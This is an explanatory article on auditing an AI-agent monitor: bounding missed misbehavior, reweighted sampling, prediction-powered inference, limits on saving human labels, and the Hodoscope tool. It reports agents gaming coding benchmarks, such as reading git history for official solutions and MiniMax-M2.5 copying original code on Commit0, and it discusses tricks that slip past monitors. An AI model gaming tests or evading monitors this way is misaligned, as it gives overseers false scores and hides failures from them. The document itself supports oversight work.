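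A rate of 1 in 1,000 may still be too high. The monitor in the example leaves 94,925 cases unflagged each week, and 20 of them are bad. If reviewers audit 3,000 of these and find none bad, there could still be up to 95 bad cases among the 94,925. They therefore couldn't tell whether the monitor catches 80% of misbehavior, as it does here, or less than half. To rule out rates above the true one, 20 in 94,925, they would need to audit about 14,000 cases and find none bad.

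The bound also assumes that auditors recognize all the misbehavior they see. If they recognize only 60% of it, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (0.6n), or 5 ÷ n, and 3,000 clean ratings rule out only rates above 1 in 600. The developer can estimate the share that auditors recognize by planting known misbehavior among the audit cases, but the estimate will be too high if the planted cases are easier to spot than real ones. If no auditor can recognize a particular trick, auditing more cases won't reveal it.

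### Reading more of the suspicious cases

Auditors will find more if they read more of the cases that look somewhat suspicious, such as those just below the monitor's threshold. To keep the estimated rate correct, the developer then has to weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated number of bad cases = sum of (1 ÷ chance of selection) over the bad cases found

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, long used in survey research, weights each audited case by the inverse of its chance of being selected. If auditors read 400 of 5,000 suspicious cases, each bad case they find counts as 12.5 bad cases. If they read 100 of the other 89,925 cases, each bad one counts as about 900.

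Suppose 15 of the week's 20 missed cases are among the 5,000 most suspicious unflagged ones. The table shows three ways to allocate 500 ratings. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in the estimated number of missed cases.

| Ratings of the 5,000 suspicious cases | Ratings of the other 89,925 | Bad cases auditors read, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 (simple random sample) | 474 | 0.1 | 62 |
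| 145 | 355 | 0.45 | 42 |
| 400 | 100 | 1.2 | 68 |

Putting most of the ratings into the suspicious group helps find misbehavior but measures it poorly. The five bad cases among the 89,925 contribute most of the uncertainty, and 100 ratings are too few to estimate their number well. The middle row has the lowest standard error. A simple random sample would need about 1,065 ratings to match it, so moderate oversampling roughly halves the number of ratings needed.

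With one week of ratings, even the smallest standard error is twice the number being estimated. The developer would have to pool many weeks of ratings and assume that the rate stays roughly constant.

Reweighting is correct on average only if every case has some chance of selection and the developer knows that chance. A developer who audits only the suspicious group learns nothing about the rest. The saving also depends on how informative the suspicion scores are. The run with the doctored clock would have been in the less suspicious group. If auditors read 100 cases from that group and find nothing, they can rule out only rates above 3%, so the group could still contain up to about 2,700 cases of misbehavior.

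### Using the monitor's verdicts to estimate a rate

The monitor has already given a verdict on all 100,000 cases. Counting its flags would give a precise but wrong estimate, since it flags 5,075 cases when only 100 are bad. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to correct this kind of bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula for an average as

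estimate = (1/N)·Σ f(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n)·Σ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)

The first sum runs over N cases that have only the monitor's verdict, f, which is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise. The second runs over the n cases that people have also rated, where y is the human label. The second sum measures how far the monitor's flags exceed the human labels on average, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call this correction the rectifier.

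Suppose a monitor flags 12.5% of all cases. Auditors rate a random sample of 500 and find misbehavior in 10.4%, while the monitor flags 12.8% of the same sample. The monitor's rate is 2.4 points too high on the sample, so the estimated rate of misbehavior across all cases is 12.5 − 2.4 = 10.1%.

The correction works even if the monitor is badly biased, but the 500 cases must be a random sample from the same stream, or the developer must reweight them. The basic method also requires that the monitor was not trained on those 500 labels. The correction removes only the monitor's bias, so if the auditors overlook doctored clocks, the estimate will leave them out too.

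A poor monitor can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. At a base rate of 0.1%, the monitor with rates of 80% and 5% would make the standard error about seven times larger, because its false alarms vary far more from sample to sample than the rare misbehavior does. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable weight, λ:

estimate = λ·(1/N)·Σ f(x̃ᵢ) + (1/n)·Σ (yⱼ − λ·f(xⱼ))

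Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and setting it to 0 gives the plain average of the human labels. The best λ does at least as well as using the human labels alone.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's true positive and false positive rates into the estimate. The simplest calculation of this kind is

rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

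For the monitor in the example, that gives (5.075% − 5%) ÷ 75% = 0.1%, which is the true rate. But if the developer had measured the false positive rate as 5.1% instead of 5%, the result would be negative. When misbehavior is rare, this calculation needs a more accurate false positive rate than most developers could measure.

### How many human labels a monitor can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out the most that any such correction can save. They considered yes-or-no verdicts and randomly chosen human labels. If ρ is the correlation between the machine's verdicts and the true labels, then n human labels can be worth at most

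n ÷ (1 − ρ²)

however many machine verdicts there are. The table applies this to 500 human labels and the monitor with rates of 80% and 5%.

| Base rate | ρ² | 500 labels are worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.46 | 931 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 557 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 506 |

At the company's base rate of 0.1%, the monitor's 100,000 verdicts improve the estimate about as much as six extra human ratings would. Prediction-powered inference is much more useful for common problems, such as mild overstatement in an agent's reports.

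Their main theorem is that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the system it judges. Such a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. This limit applies even to strong monitors when misbehavior is rare. An agent that behaves well in 99.9% of cases is "right" more often than a monitor whose verdicts are correct 95% of the time. The monitor's errors are then more common than the misbehavior, so measuring them takes about as much human work as measuring the misbehavior directly.

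High agreement with human labels doesn't remove the limit. At this base rate, a monitor that almost never flags anything would agree with the truth 99.9% of the time but save almost nothing.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the possible savings on real data from multiple-choice questions and comparisons of chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the savings factor stayed below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The models they tested are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models a developer uses.

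Larger savings in human labels are possible. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system it judges could in principle cut the labels needed to a quarter, which could happen when misbehavior is common and easy to recognize. Graded scores also helped somewhat in the tests. The theorem assumes uniform sampling, so it doesn't cover oversampling suspicious cases, but the same limit applies within each group of cases.

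### Looking for misbehavior that nobody has named

An audit sample is an inefficient way to discover new kinds of misbehavior, and a monitor may not recognize them. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from the coding test SWE-bench. Some agents used the command "git log" to find the official solution in a project's history, and Claude Opus 4.6 rated the command as not suspicious until it also received a report describing the problem.

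Their tool, Hodoscope, directs people to unusual behavior without a list of what counts as misbehavior. It needs at least two groups of transcripts, such as several models on one test or one model on several tests. A language model summarizes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, leaving out details such as file names. The software then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together. For each point on the map it computes

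difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

Areas where the difference is high show what one group does unusually often. Hodoscope can also rank actions for review, favoring those in these areas and those far from actions already on the list. A person reads the ranked actions and decides whether anything is wrong.

On Commit0, a test in which agents have to rewrite missing code, the map showed that MiniMax-M2.5 looked at the project's history unusually often. It was copying the original code from that history, using a loophole nobody had reported. After the maintainers closed the loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

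Zhong and colleagues then measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read to reach the first confirmed misbehavior. The averages on three test sets were 1, 4 and 3 in Hodoscope's order and 6, 91 and 29 in random order, so the tool reduced the reading by a factor of 6 to 23.

What people find this way can also improve a monitor, though not always. Zhong and colleagues added six examples to the instructions of language models monitoring for reward hacking. For GPT-4o-mini, an old and weak monitor, the AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.68. For the much stronger GPT-5.4-mini, it fell from 0.97 to 0.93, and the detection rate at a 5% false positive rate fell from 86% to 58%. The examples may have made it focus on particular tricks. Developers should therefore retest a monitor after adding examples.

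The savings would probably be smaller for rare misbehavior. In two of the test sets, the misbehavior made up 1% to 2% of the actions, and Zhong and colleagues warn that behavior that appears in only one run may not form a visible cluster. The tool also loses its advantage if every group misbehaves equally often. It can't replace a random audit, because the cases it finds don't show how common the misbehavior is.

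### Dividing 1,000 ratings a week

Suppose the company doubles its budget to 1,000 ratings a week. It could use them all on randomly chosen flagged cases and feed them into the combined score, or it could use 800 that way and have separate auditors read 200 random unflagged cases. The table assumes the same monitor as before, with reviewers and auditors who recognize 60% of misbehavior independently of the monitor.

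| | All 1,000 in the score | 800 in the score, 200 for audit |
|---|---|---|
| Real flagged cases that people read each week | 16 | 13 |
| Of these, cases the reviewer also flags | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Chance of noticing, within a week, a new trick in 2% of unflagged cases | 0% | 91% |
| Upper bound on missed cases per week after a clean year | None | 46 |

Holding back 200 ratings means confirming about two fewer cases a week. In an ordinary week, the auditors would almost certainly find nothing. They would come across one of the 20 missed cases about twice a year and might not recognize it.

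The audit is much better at revealing large failures. If agents discovered a trick that the monitor always misses, and it spread to 2% of the unflagged cases, there would be about 1,900 bad runs a week. The auditors would probably notice within a week, or within a month if it spread to only 0.5%. A company that used every rating in the score, leaving none for an audit, might never find out.

If the company uses all 1,000 ratings in the score, it doesn't know how much the monitor misses and has no separate ratings to test the score. Holding back 200 leaves 200 more flagged cases unread and still isn't enough to measure a miss rate as low as 20 in 94,925 within a year. The company also doesn't know whether the score is right about the 800 cases that people rated. Auditors could check this by using some of their 200 ratings to re-rate a random sample of those cases blind.

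Confirming two fewer cases a week seems worthwhile to notice a failure that could hide 1,900, unless the flagged cases include something as serious as sabotage. The company could also hold back more than 200 after it releases a new agent or retrains the monitor, when a sudden failure is most likely.
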